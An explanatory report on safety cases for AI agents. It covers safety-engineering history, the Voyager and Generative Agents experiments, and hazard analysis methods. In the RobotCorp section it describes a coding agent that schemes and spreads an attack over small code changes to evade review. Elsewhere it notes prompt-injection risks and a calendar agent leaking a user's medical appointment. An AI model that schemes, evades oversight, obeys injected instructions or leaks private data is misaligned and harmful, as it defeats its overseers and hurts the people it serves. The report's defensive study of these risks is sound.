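# Safety and assurance requirements for AI agents that act in the real world

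## What is a safety case, and when does an agent need one?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies that run oil platforms and railways, or that make medical devices, write safety cases, often because a regulator will not let them operate or sell without one. Some AI developers have adopted the method. It is especially relevant to AI agents, which are language models that are connected to tools and can choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent might act on one by changing a customer's record, paying an invoice or running commands on a server before anyone checks it.

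### How an agent acts

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a request that other software carries out, as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains. That software, called the harness, is an ordinary program that also passes information to the model and enforces rules. Each request for one action, such as running a command or sending an email, is a tool call.

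Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model processes the prompt and returns either a final message or a tool call.
3. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
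4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

In Bolin's example, a user asks an agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's documentation. The model requests the existing file, the harness fetches it, and the model can then propose an edit. One user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. At the end, the user gets a short message saying that the work is complete, but the main product is whatever the agent changed on the machine.

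According to Bolin's account, Codex runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits access to files and the network. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, and the servers behind them can change the list of tools during a conversation. Two companies could therefore use the same model and face quite different dangers, so a safety case has to cover the model, the harness and the tools together.

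Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the best models then available had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person around 50 minutes. The length of task that models could complete at this rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models' abilities have since begun to exceed what the tests can measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

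### What makes an action consequential

A consequential action is one whose effects reach people, property or records outside the test or workspace. Whether a tool call is consequential depends on the system it acts on. A command that deletes a table is harmless in a practice database but may be disastrous in one that holds a hospital's appointments. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, and Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a small town, took thousands of actions with almost no consequences of this kind because they could only affect things inside a game world.

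Outside such worlds, whether an agent needs a safety case depends largely on who bears the effects of its actions. A programmer who lets an agent edit a private copy of some code has accepted the risk and can inspect the result. If the agent edits a live website instead, it exposes customers to a risk they never accepted, and most of them will not know an agent is involved. It also matters whether the effects last. A user can delete a draft email but can't undo its effects once someone has read it. A refund returns the money from a mistaken payment, but the customer may have missed the rent in the meantime.

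Rare errors become frequent when agents take many actions. Suppose one action in 10,000 does real damage. An employee who takes 100 such actions a day will do damage about once in 100 working days. At the same error rate, a company whose agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day, with 300 tool calls each, will have about 30 damaging errors a day. According to METR, agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully. Having a supervisor read every step gives up much of that speed, but a supervisor who reads only the final message learns of a mistake after it has happened.

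### The parts of a safety case

The definition at the start of this section follows the British Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which many later authors have borrowed. A safety case has claims, which are statements that its author has to show to be true. Evidence consists of the test results, records, analyses and calculations that bear on the claims. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and explains why this evidence should persuade anyone of this claim. Here is an invented example for an infusion pump, the bedside device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein:

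- Claim: the pump does not deliver more than the prescribed dose.
- Argument: an overdose can happen only if the motor runs too fast, and a separate sensor cuts the power whenever the flow exceeds the set rate.
- Evidence: in 10,000 bench tests with a deliberately faulty motor, the sensor cut the power every time.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In this example, the hazard is a flow above the prescribed rate. Risk combines the likelihood of a hazardous event with the severity of its consequences, so a frequent trivial leak and a very rare fatal overdose might both deserve attention.

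If a nurse types in a rate ten times too high, the motor runs at that rate, the sensor detects no fault, and the patient gets an overdose. The claim is then false even though all 10,000 test results are correct, because the argument left out a cause of overdose. Safety engineers call a specific reason for doubt like this a defeater. A defeater can also concern the evidence, for example if the test laboratory used a newer sensor than the one in the pumps on sale. Much of the work in a safety case is finding defeaters, then either answering them or narrowing the claim.

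The claim also holds only within an operating domain, which is the set of tasks, systems, users and conditions the argument covers. The pump's domain might be adult patients, a list of drugs and a ward with trained staff. A hospital that sends the pump home with a patient is using it outside that domain and needs to review the case. A company that built an agent to answer questions about orders and then lets it issue refunds also needs to review its case, even if the code hasn't changed.

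Large safety cases contain hundreds of claims, each supported by smaller ones, and engineers often draw them as diagrams. The most common method is goal structuring notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The main claim, or goal, is at the top, and lines run down from it through the reasoning to smaller goals and then to the evidence. A group of companies and academics published a standard for the notation in 2011.

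Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, objected to the diagrams, arguing that an author who starts from the goal "the aircraft is acceptably safe" has already assumed the answer and will tend to collect whatever supports it. He also thought that the charts consultants produced, some of them yards long, had become an end in themselves. Tim Kelly, who did much to develop the notation, and Ibrahim Habli had warned in 2007 that a diagram only depicts a safety case. The risk of selecting favourable evidence is greater when the company that writes the case profits from a favourable conclusion, as an AI developer does.

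### Piper Alpha and "reasonably practicable"

One of the best-known legal requirements for a safety case comes from the offshore oil industry. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended a new approach to major accidents, which Britain put into law with regulations in 1992. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, describes the scheme. Operators had to submit a safety case for each installation, showing that they had adequate systems for managing safety and that their measures reduced the risk to workers from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. From 30 November 1995 it was unlawful to run an installation unless HSE had accepted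 its safety case.

HSE reported preliminary evidence of a substantial reduction in risk under the regulations, and said that managers generally supported safety cases. However, it took its risk figures from a limited number of the safety cases themselves, and acknowledged that the industry had also made changes of its own after the disaster. Of 21 companies in a survey of senior managers, nine said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety; most of the others credited Cullen's report. Compliance had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Many managers complained about bureaucracy, and one about having to write separate cases for installations of identical design. Some also distrusted the numerical risk estimates, which outside contractors had often produced.

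The method spread anyway. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the European Union extended safety cases to offshore oil and gas across its member states. Britain's version took effect on 19 July 2015, as HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)(Safety Case etc) Regulations 2015* (2015) records. Regulators also use safety cases in aviation, rail, road vehicles and medical devices. In 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance calling for them from infusion pump makers.

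The British standard for how safe is safe enough is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which allows some risk to remain. English law has relied on a 1949 ruling, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, under which an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A precaution can therefore be required even when it costs more than the harm it prevents. Imagine that an extra check on an agent's refunds would cost a company £20,000 a year and prevent £15,000 a year of harm to customers. A simple cost-benefit comparison would reject the check, but ALARP would very probably require it, because £20,000 is not grossly disproportionate to £15,000. If the check cost £2 million a year, the company could reasonably leave it out. HSE has never fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate,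 and expects companies to argue each case on its circumstances. It also treats some risks as too great to accept whatever the benefit.

The test requires some estimate of the risk. An oil company can base its estimate on decades of records about how valves and pipes fail, but the operator of a new agent has far less data and may replace the model before collecting much.

### Benchmarks and checklists

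Developers usually report an agent's abilities as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. METR's time horizon is a careful example. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the time people took to the agent's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can safely work alone.

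An agent fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, and the metric doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. An agent that stops and asks for help gets the same score as one that wipes a disk, yet that difference is most of what matters for a safety case. The time horizon also measures much lower reliability than a safety case may need. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success and explains that an accurate figure for 99% would need many more tasks, all of them very short. Even 99% would alarm an operator whose agents make 300,000 tool calls a day if the remaining 1% did lasting harm.

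An average also doesn't show which tasks an agent will fail. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also self-contained, clearly specified and easy to score automatically, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. A benchmark score can still serve as evidence in a safety case if the author explains why the result should hold in the operating domain.

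A checklist has a different weakness, which is that its author decides in advance which precautions matter. A company complies by completing it, on the assumption that a system built this way will be safe. This works well for familiar machines with known faults. In a safety case, the company must identify the hazards of its own system and defend its answer to each. That suits agents better, because two agents with the same model may have quite different tools, and therefore different hazards. However, checklists are cheaper and harder to manipulate, and many safety cases include completed ones as evidence.

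### When an agent needs one

In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, set out how safety cases might work for AI systems. It expected the cases to combine experiments, mathematical and conceptual arguments, and facts about the company and the setting in which it uses the system. It also wanted negative evidence, such as the failure of a well-motivated team of attackers to break the safeguards. Anthropic's plans already included "affirmative cases" for its more capable models, and Google DeepMind's included safety cases that a team of attackers would test. AISI did not think anyone could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of the time, because the theory was missing, so it proposed detailed sketches of parts of such cases.

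For the models of 2024, AISI accepted a simpler argument that the gravest risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, were not a concern, because tests showed that the models lacked the necessary abilities. That argument weakens as models improve, and they have improved a great deal since. It was never much use for ruling out everyday harms, because an agent needs the same abilities to send a refund to the right customer as to send it to the wrong one.

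For everyday harms, how extensive a safety case needs to be depends on what the agent can access. If an agent only summarises documents in a closed workspace, its operator may need no more than a page, with evidence that nothing leaves it. Once the agent can take consequential actions, the operator needs a fuller case, and the detail should grow with the number of people affected and the difficulty of repairing the harm. Much of the case will concern the software around the model. This software enforces permissions, which are rules about which actions the agent may take on which resources. Sandboxing confines the agent to an isolated environment to limit what its actions can affect. Rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state to reduce lasting damage.

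## How did game worlds protect Voyager and Generative Agents from their own mistakes?

Voyager and Generative Agents let language models act for long periods with few safeguards of this kind. Both systems made many mistakes, but nearly all were harmless because they happened inside a game.

### How the two systems worked

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to Minecraft, in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools. Minecraft doesn't set players a final goal, so the researchers gave the system one, which was to discover as many different things as possible. It then ran in a loop:

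1. GPT-4 proposed a task, such as mining three logs, after reading a description of the bot's situation and a list of the tasks it had already completed or failed.
2. GPT-4 wrote a JavaScript program to carry out the task.
3. The harness ran the program in the game and collected the results, including any error messages.
4. A second GPT-4 agent, the critic, judged whether the bot had completed the task. If it hadn't, the critic suggested a correction and the system tried again.
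5. If the critic reported success, the harness saved the program in a library for later use. After four failed rounds, the system moved on to another task.

Voyager's programs controlled the bot through a fixed set of functions, such as mineBlock, craftItem and killMob. Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, about 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs.

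*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) used a weaker model, GPT-3.5, to play 25 characters in a town called Smallville. Each character started with a paragraph of biography and kept a written record of what it saw and did. Before a character acted, the software searched this record for memories that were recent, important and relevant to the situation, and put the best matches in the model's prompt. One character, Isabella, started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party. By the end of the simulation's two game days, 12 others had heard about it and five had turned up. Of the seven who stayed away, four told the researchers they were interested but had never planned to go.

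A character in Generative Agents acted by producing a sentence, such as "making espresso for a customer". A server tracked each character's location and activity, and moved the character to the right place. The software then asked the language model what had happened to the coffee machine, and changed its status from "off" to "brewing coffee". The espresso could therefore fail only if the model wrote that it had. Voyager's programs were tested more strictly, because they didn't work if they broke Minecraft's own rules.

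### How the games absorbed mistakes

When a Voyager bot died, the harness revived it near the closest ground with everything it had been carrying. Players who die in an ordinary game of Minecraft drop their possessions and may never get them back, but Wang and colleagues changed this so that the bot could keep exploring. MineDojo, the project that published Voyager's code, also tells users to create a new single-player world at the "Peaceful" difficulty, which has no hostile monsters, and explains how to resume a run from a saved checkpoint. The bots in the original experiments probably did meet monsters at times, since they collected rotten flesh and gunpowder, which zombies and creepers drop, but they lost little except time when they died.

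*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on agents that learn by trial and error, had already observed that an agent that loses an Atari game gets to play again, so it has no strong reason to be careful. A robot that drives off a cliff may be too damaged to learn from the mistake. The learning algorithms of the time found out about bad outcomes only by reaching them. Voyager often learned in a similar way. For example, it discovered that Minecraft has no acacia axe by trying to make one.

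*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) applies the same point to exploration, which involves taking actions whose consequences the agent doesn't understand well. In a video game, the worst result might be a lower score. Voyager's instructions encouraged exploration by asking for novel tasks and discouraging repetition. This is a good way to collect items in a game, but in work such as accounting, it is usually better for an agent to do the same thing every time.

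Minecraft also made many errors obvious. Voyager sometimes set itself the task of making a copper sword or chestplate, which didn't exist in the game at the time. It tried to burn cobblestone as fuel and wrote programs that called functions it hadn't been given. These attempts failed, and the harness passed any error message back to GPT-4 for the next one. An agent working with real records may get no such warning. If it refunds the wrong order, the payment system will report success, because the order exists and the refund went through.

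Smallville had silent errors too. The shops closed at around 5 pm, but a few characters went in later. The college dormitory's bathroom was for one person, but some characters entered while it was occupied, apparently because the model treated it as a typical dormitory bathroom with room for several people. Park and colleagues suggested describing it to the model as a "one-person bathroom". That would probably have helped, but only if the model acted on the description. A lock in the game software would have kept the second character out regardless. These errors only made the characters seem less lifelike, so the researchers had little need for locks.

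Nobody outside the games could be hurt, either. Voyager was alone in its world, and the people whom Smallville's characters walked in on were fictional. Simulating two days for the 25 characters took the researchers several real days and thousands of dollars in model fees.

Voyager's isolation depended partly on instructions that GPT-4 could ignore. The prompt told the model which functions to use, for example to mine with mineBlock rather than the lower-level digging command. The programs it wrote ran in Node.js, a general-purpose system for running JavaScript, and a Node.js program can normally read and delete files on its host computer. Wang and colleagues report no accident of this kind, and an agent trying to mine iron has little reason to delete files. On a public game server, however, another player might have tricked it into doing so with a malicious message.

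### Why the absence of attackers mattered

A user of Generative Agents could direct a character by speaking as its "inner voice". When a user told a character called John that he was going to run for election, John decided to run and told his wife and son. This feature is convenient for a game designer, but a stranger with the same power over a company's agent might tell it to change a supplier's bank details.

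The characters were also easily led by one another. Other characters suggested that Isabella's party should include a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. These ideas didn't fit her interests, but she rarely said no, and over time her interests shifted towards theirs. Park and colleagues thought the model's training had probably made the characters too cooperative. They also warned that a carefully written conversation might convince a character that something had happened when it hadn't. They didn't test such attacks, and said their agents' robustness was largely unknown.

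Diamond and Banerjee (2024), in *On the Ethical Considerations of Generative Agents*, considered what could happen outside a game. An agent with a long memory is useful for more tasks, so its operator may give it access to more sensitive information and services. An attacker who takes control of the agent gains that access and might be able to use it to hijack other agents, much as a computer worm spreads. Diamond and Banerjee recommended sandboxing agents and requiring a person to authenticate before an agent can use sensitive services. They also urged developers to ask whether they should use such an agent at all. Their position paper reports no experiments on how well these precautions work, but the concern follows directly from the design of Smallville's characters, which were built to believe their neighbours.

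### Who decided that a task had succeeded?

Voyager depended heavily on its critic. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the bot found 73% fewer items, a larger drop than from removing either of the other kinds of feedback. The critic's job was often easy. If the task was to mine three logs and the inventory showed two oak logs and two spruce logs, the critic only had to add them up.

The researchers made success easier to check by limiting the tasks Voyager attempted. Voyager couldn't see the screen, so it received a text description of the bot's inventory, health, position and surroundings, taken from the game's own data. This description was generally reliable but left some things out, such as the contents of chests the bot had not opened. The instructions for choosing tasks therefore ruled out building, placing, planting and trading, because the bot's status alone wouldn't show whether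 it had succeeded. Few businesses can drop a task just because the result is hard to check. An agent that answers complaints, for example, has to answer them even though its records may not show whether the customer was satisfied.

The critic still sometimes failed to recognise that spider string in the inventory meant the bot had killed a spider. In Minecraft, the bot could kill another one. If a payment agent used the same loop and its critic repeatedly failed to recognise a successful payment, the agent could pay a supplier four times before giving up. If the critic instead accepted a failed payment as successful, the harness would save the faulty program, and later programs might build on it. Wang and colleagues say the critic failed occasionally, but they give no error rate. An operator would need one before relying on a critic for payments.

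Generative Agents had even less independent checking, since the model decided both what a character did and what happened as a result. The characters also embellished what they knew. Isabella told an interviewer that another character would make an announcement the next day, although the two had never discussed one. A different character said her neighbour Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations*, which is by an 18th-century economist of the same name. Park and colleagues could measure one kind of invention because they had a complete record of each character's experience. They checked 453 answers about whom the characters knew against these records and found that six (1.3%) were made up.

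The Smallville software used the model as a safety check. According to Diamond and Banerjee, it had the model score how strongly a user's message treated a character as human, and rejected the message if the score was too high. They objected that nobody had tested whether the model's scores were accurate, and that nothing stopped users from deliberately evading the check.

### What the experiments show

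Neither group claimed to have shown that its agents were safe. Wang and colleagues called Minecraft "safe and harmless" and wrote that using Voyager in physical robots would require additional attention and safety constraints set by people. In the Generative Agents paper, Park and colleagues warned that if an application in someone's home misjudged what the user wanted, it could cause anything from annoyance to outright harm. They said they had reduced this risk by working in a video game, where such harm was unlikely.

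Park and colleagues also proposed that companies hosting such agents keep an audit log of their inputs and outputs. They were mainly concerned that people might use agents for deepfakes, misinformation or targeted persuasion. A log wouldn't prevent this misuse, but it would help companies detect it and intervene, and the risk of exposure might deter some people. A log also helps investigators reconstruct an agent's mistakes, but only after they happen.

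Choosing a harmless environment was probably the most effective precaution available to either group. A safety case for Voyager could have been very short, because its main claim would have been that the agent couldn't harm anyone outside the game. The evidence would have concerned Minecraft and the computer running it, with little about GPT-4's behaviour. If someone connected the same agent to a company's stock system, most of that evidence would no longer apply, even if the model and its success rate stayed the same.

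The experiments' results couldn't replace that evidence, because they measured other things. Wang and colleagues counted the items Voyager found, the distance it travelled and the tools it learned to make. A bot that died several times on its way to a diamond got the same credit for it as a careful one, unless the deaths used up extra rounds. Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rank answers by how believable they were, but a believable character may still be careless. The full system ranked above versions with parts of the memory removed, and above people paid to answer in character.

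It is much easier to find out why an agent succeeds or fails in a game world than in a live system. Wang and colleagues could remove one component of Voyager, start again and compare the results. Voyager found 93% fewer items when they replaced its task selection with a random list. They also emptied the bot's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. It completed every task in all three attempts. Three attempts is a small sample, but a company could hardly run even that test on live customer accounts.

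Failures in a simple world can also be useful warnings. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduces a set of small test environments for learning agents, argues that an agent that behaves unsafely in such simple settings is also unlikely to behave safely in the real world, where testing is much harder. If an agent invents copper swords in Minecraft, its operator has good reason to check for invented product codes. But safe behavior in a simple world doesn't show that an agent will be safe in the real one. An agent that never invents copper swords in Minecraft might still invent a product code in a warehouse, where it has different information and tools.

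### What a real deployment has to supply

Governments have started to publish advice on the safeguards that agents need outside game worlds. In January 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) launched guidance for organisations that use agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists some of the main recommendations. Organisations should follow the principle of least privilege, giving an agent only the access that its present task needs. People should be able to review, intercept or override its actions, especially those with real-world effects. Before release, the organisation should test whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy and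 uses its tools accurately, whereas Voyager's experiments mostly measured task completion.

In May 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published joint guidance with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its announcement listed privilege escalation, in which a program gains more access than its operator intended, and gaps in accountability among the new risks (CISA, 2026). Neither was much of a concern in Smallville, where a character with extra access might have entered a closed shop, but no one would have needed to be held accountable.

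The table below lists the features that protected the 2023 systems and what an operator would need in their place. Better models will make fewer of Voyager's mistakes, but the operator still has to plan for the rest.

| Feature of the game worlds | What a real deployment must supply |
|---|---|
| Free revival and new worlds | Backups and a tested method of rollback. Where rollback can't reach the effects, a way to offset them, such as a refund. A check before any action that neither can repair. |
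| Closed set of actions | Permissions that software outside the model enforces, and a sandbox for any code the agent writes. |
| Reliable and nearly complete state | Up-to-date information from the systems that hold the records, and a rule that the agent stops when important information is missing or contradictory. |
| No third parties | An assessment of whom the agent could harm, limits on the size and number of its actions, and a named person who is responsible for putting mistakes right. |
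| No attackers | Defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, and tests by people who try to mislead the agent. |
| Success judged by the model | Independent evidence of the result, such as the bank's record of a payment, a measured error rate for any model that acts as a judge, and a safeguard against repeating an action that has already worked. |

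## What must the safety case claim, and how does the argument break down?

An operator that has backups, permissions and reviewers still has to show that together they make its agent safe enough. The argument starts from one sentence, the top claim, which must be precise enough for evidence to prove it wrong. "Our agent is safe" is too vague because nobody could say what would count against it.

### What the top claim must fix

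Take an invented retailer that uses an agent to maintain its customer database. The agent corrects addresses, merges duplicate records and closes accounts when customers ask, and it takes 2,000 actions a week. The retailer wants to claim that the chance of the agent causing an unrecoverable loss of customer records is below 1 in 10,000 over the next 13 weeks. Before anyone can check this claim, the retailer has to settle some details:

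- The model and harness: the claim covers one version of each. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out, many companies rent their models from suppliers that can update them without notice. The retailer therefore needs a fixed version, or a way to detect changes.
- The tools: an agent that edits one record at a time through a form is a different system from one that can run any database command.
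- The operating domain: this might be routine maintenance of live records, but not moving the whole database to a new supplier.
- The harm: a loss is unrecoverable if the retailer can't fully restore the record. A deletion that the customer asked for doesn't count.
- The probability and the period: neither means much alone. A chance of 1 in 10,000 every 13 weeks is about 1 in 2,500 a year. If 2,500 retailers ran agents with exactly this risk, one of them would lose records in a typical year.

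The retailer also has to justify the target. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests looking at published standards, the performance of an existing system and the views of people who know the setting well. The retailer could start with how often its staff lost records before it had an agent.

### The RobotCorp trial

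Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to write a case of this kind for RobotCorp, an imaginary company that builds robots to work alongside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The top claim, published in August 2026, is that the chance of this agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Harm is unacceptable if it costs more than $10 million, kills anyone or injures more than one person. Harm from code that the agent writes in those three months counts for as long as the robots containing it are in use.

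The claim covers updates to the agent, provided that whenever RobotCorp changes the model, the harness or the permissions, the agent may only propose code until the company has repeated its tests.

The team first tried to reuse Google DeepMind's published safety case for the same model, Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its operator doesn't share. The case transferred badly because it covered use inside Google, under Google's own oversight, and Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean damage of more than $1 billion. A customer gets the model without Google's oversight and may find far smaller losses unacceptable.

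The team therefore wrote a new case, which shares out the permitted risk among possible causes:

- Harm that involves human malice: less than 1 in 20,000. The team left this to a separate safety case.
- Harm without human malice: less than 1 in 20,000, made up of
  - the agent's mistakes: less than 1 in 40,000, which the team also left to a separate case
  - scheming by the agent: less than 1 in 40,000.

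Each step in such an argument needs a warrant, the reason the smaller claims together support the larger one. The warrant here is that every harmful scenario belongs to exactly one branch, so the probabilities can be added. The team records as a defeater that nobody has tested this rule on scenarios with several causes. A scenario that belonged to no branch would be a serious problem, because the total would leave it out. Overlap between branches would matter less, since counting a scenario twice only overstates the risk.

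Barrett and colleagues developed only the scheming branch in detail, and mainly the part about harm that reaches people through the robots' code. They make three arguments for this part. The first, which they took from Google DeepMind and expect to drop, is that the agent lacks the ability to scheme. The second is that physical limits that software can't override would prevent the robot from injuring people even if harmful code got through. The third is that checks would catch harmful code before it entered the product.

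These checks have to work against a demanding opponent. The team assumes that the agent writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, can read the entire codebase and review process, and can spread an attack over many small changes. The case makes five claims about the checks:

1. Every change matches an approved requirement, and software blocks any change that doesn't.
2. Several automated tools, which use different methods, check the code on machines that the agent can't alter.
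3. A further analysis searches the agent's whole history of changes for attacks that no single change would reveal.
4. Two people review each safety-relevant change, at first without seeing the agent's explanation of it.
5. If RobotCorp confirms that the agent has been scheming, it suspends the agent and withdraws its code until someone has checked it again.

The warrant for this part is that the checks are sufficient together, provided they don't share a way of failing. An earlier draft relied on a simpler warrant, that if oversight works on human employees, it would also work on an AI agent. The team withdrew it because no measurement could show whether it was true.

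The case lists 18 defeaters, and most are unresolved. One is that the agent may act faster than its overseers can respond. Another is that the analysis of the agent's history has no precedent, so a target can't be based on past performance. A third is that nobody has derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. The allocations are also unfinished, because the claim about product code uses the entire 1 in 40,000 allocated to scheming. That leaves nothing for harm the agent might cause directly, for example through the company's finance systems.

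Barrett and colleagues state that the safety case does not argue that the agent is safe to deploy. During the trial, they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for the controls and tests that a deployment case would need. Every item of evidence for the code checks is marked "To be gathered". A core team of four spent 12 weeks on the trial, and Barrett and colleagues say a real case would take much more effort.

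### Finding the hazards

The retailer's main concern is ordinary mistakes, which Barrett and colleagues left to another document. To argue that it has dealt with these mistakes, the retailer needs a list of the ways its agent could destroy records and a reason to think the list is reasonably complete.

One method for building the list is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed. Engineers use it in aviation and for self-driving vehicles. Leveson and Thomas, in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), divide the work into four steps:

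1. Decide which losses to prevent, and identify the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, such as a person or a program, acts on something and receives information about the result.
3. Work out how each of the controller's actions could create a hazard.
4. Work out why the controller might take that action, or why a correct action might not have its intended effect.

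A loss can involve anything that people with a stake in the system value, from a life to a company's reputation. Leveson and Thomas separate losses from hazards so that engineers concentrate on what they can control. For example, engineers at a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, but they can't control the wind that would spread it. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard is meant to define what "unsafe" means.

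The loss the retailer wants to prevent is the permanent disappearance of customer records. One hazard is that valid records are missing from the live database. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that valid records must stay in the database. A second constraint is that if valid records do go missing, the retailer must notice and restore them before the last good copy expires.

For the third step, Thomas (2013) lists four ways in which a control action can be hazardous. Applied to the retailer's agent, they might be:

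- The agent doesn't take a necessary action, such as saving a copy before a bulk change.
- The agent takes a harmful action, such as deleting a record that is still in use.
- The agent acts too early or too late. For example, it deletes a duplicate before copying the order history to the record it is keeping.
- An action stops too soon or continues too long. A job to remove test accounts might carry on into real ones.

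In the fourth step, the retailer looks for causes. According to Thomas, accidents often occur because the controller's picture of the system is wrong. The agent might be reading an hour-old copy of the database that doesn't yet include a customer's new order.

The analysis grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with only five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 hazardous control actions and 320 scenarios that explain them. Engineers have started using language models to help, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found the models effective at working through a checklist of this kind. Using the same model for the analysis and the agent is risky, because a misunderstanding that leads the agent to delete a record could also make the analysis omit that error.

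STPA suits agents because it can find hazards in which every component works. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues an explanation that mentions the appointment. The calendar and email tools both did what the agent asked. To find this hazard in advance, Doshi and colleagues list everyone with a stake in the system, ask what each of them values, and treat the opposite of each value as a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information, and one requirement is that emails leave out private details unless the user explicitly approves them. The paper recommends narrow agents partly because it is hard to write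 precise requirements for an agent that might do anything.

### York's guidance: SACE and AMLAS

The University of York has published two guides that connect hazards to a safety case. One covers the whole system and the other covers a component that uses machine learning, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems guidance*.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is the guide for whole systems. Its eight stages run from defining where the system will operate to verifying that it meets its safety requirements. SACE describes each hazardous scenario as a combination of what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. For the retailer, one such scenario is that the agent is removing duplicate records, two customers have the same name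 and address, and the agent deletes one of their records.

SACE also compares the true state of the world with the system's information about it. The table below makes this comparison for a father and son who share a name and address, and for a real duplicate.

| True state | What the agent's information indicates | Agent's decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, two records | Duplicate | Merge | Safe |
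| One customer, two records | Two customers | Leave both | Minor nuisance, such as two catalogues |
| Two customers | Duplicate | Merge and delete one record | Hazardous |
| Two customers | Two customers | Merge anyway | Hazardous |
| Two customers | Two customers | Leave both | Safe |

The two hazardous rows need different remedies. Better information, such as dates of birth, would help when the agent mistakes two people for one, but not when it already has the right information and merges the records anyway. A rule in the harness that blocks merges between records with different dates of birth would prevent both errors, as long as the dates are correct.

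A SACE safety case needs one claim for when the system is inside its operating domain and another for when it is outside. If a manager asks the retailer's agent to move the database to a new supplier, the case has to explain how the harness or the agent will recognise that the task is outside the domain, and what happens next. SACE leaves others to define "sufficiently safe", and covers only work done before the system goes into use.

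AMLAS, the guide for machine learning components, has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers use it to turn the safety requirements of the whole system into measurable requirements for the component. For example, a self-driving car may need to detect pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. For the component that processes the camera images, this might become a requirement that the box it draws around a pedestrian is at most 10% too large in any dimension.

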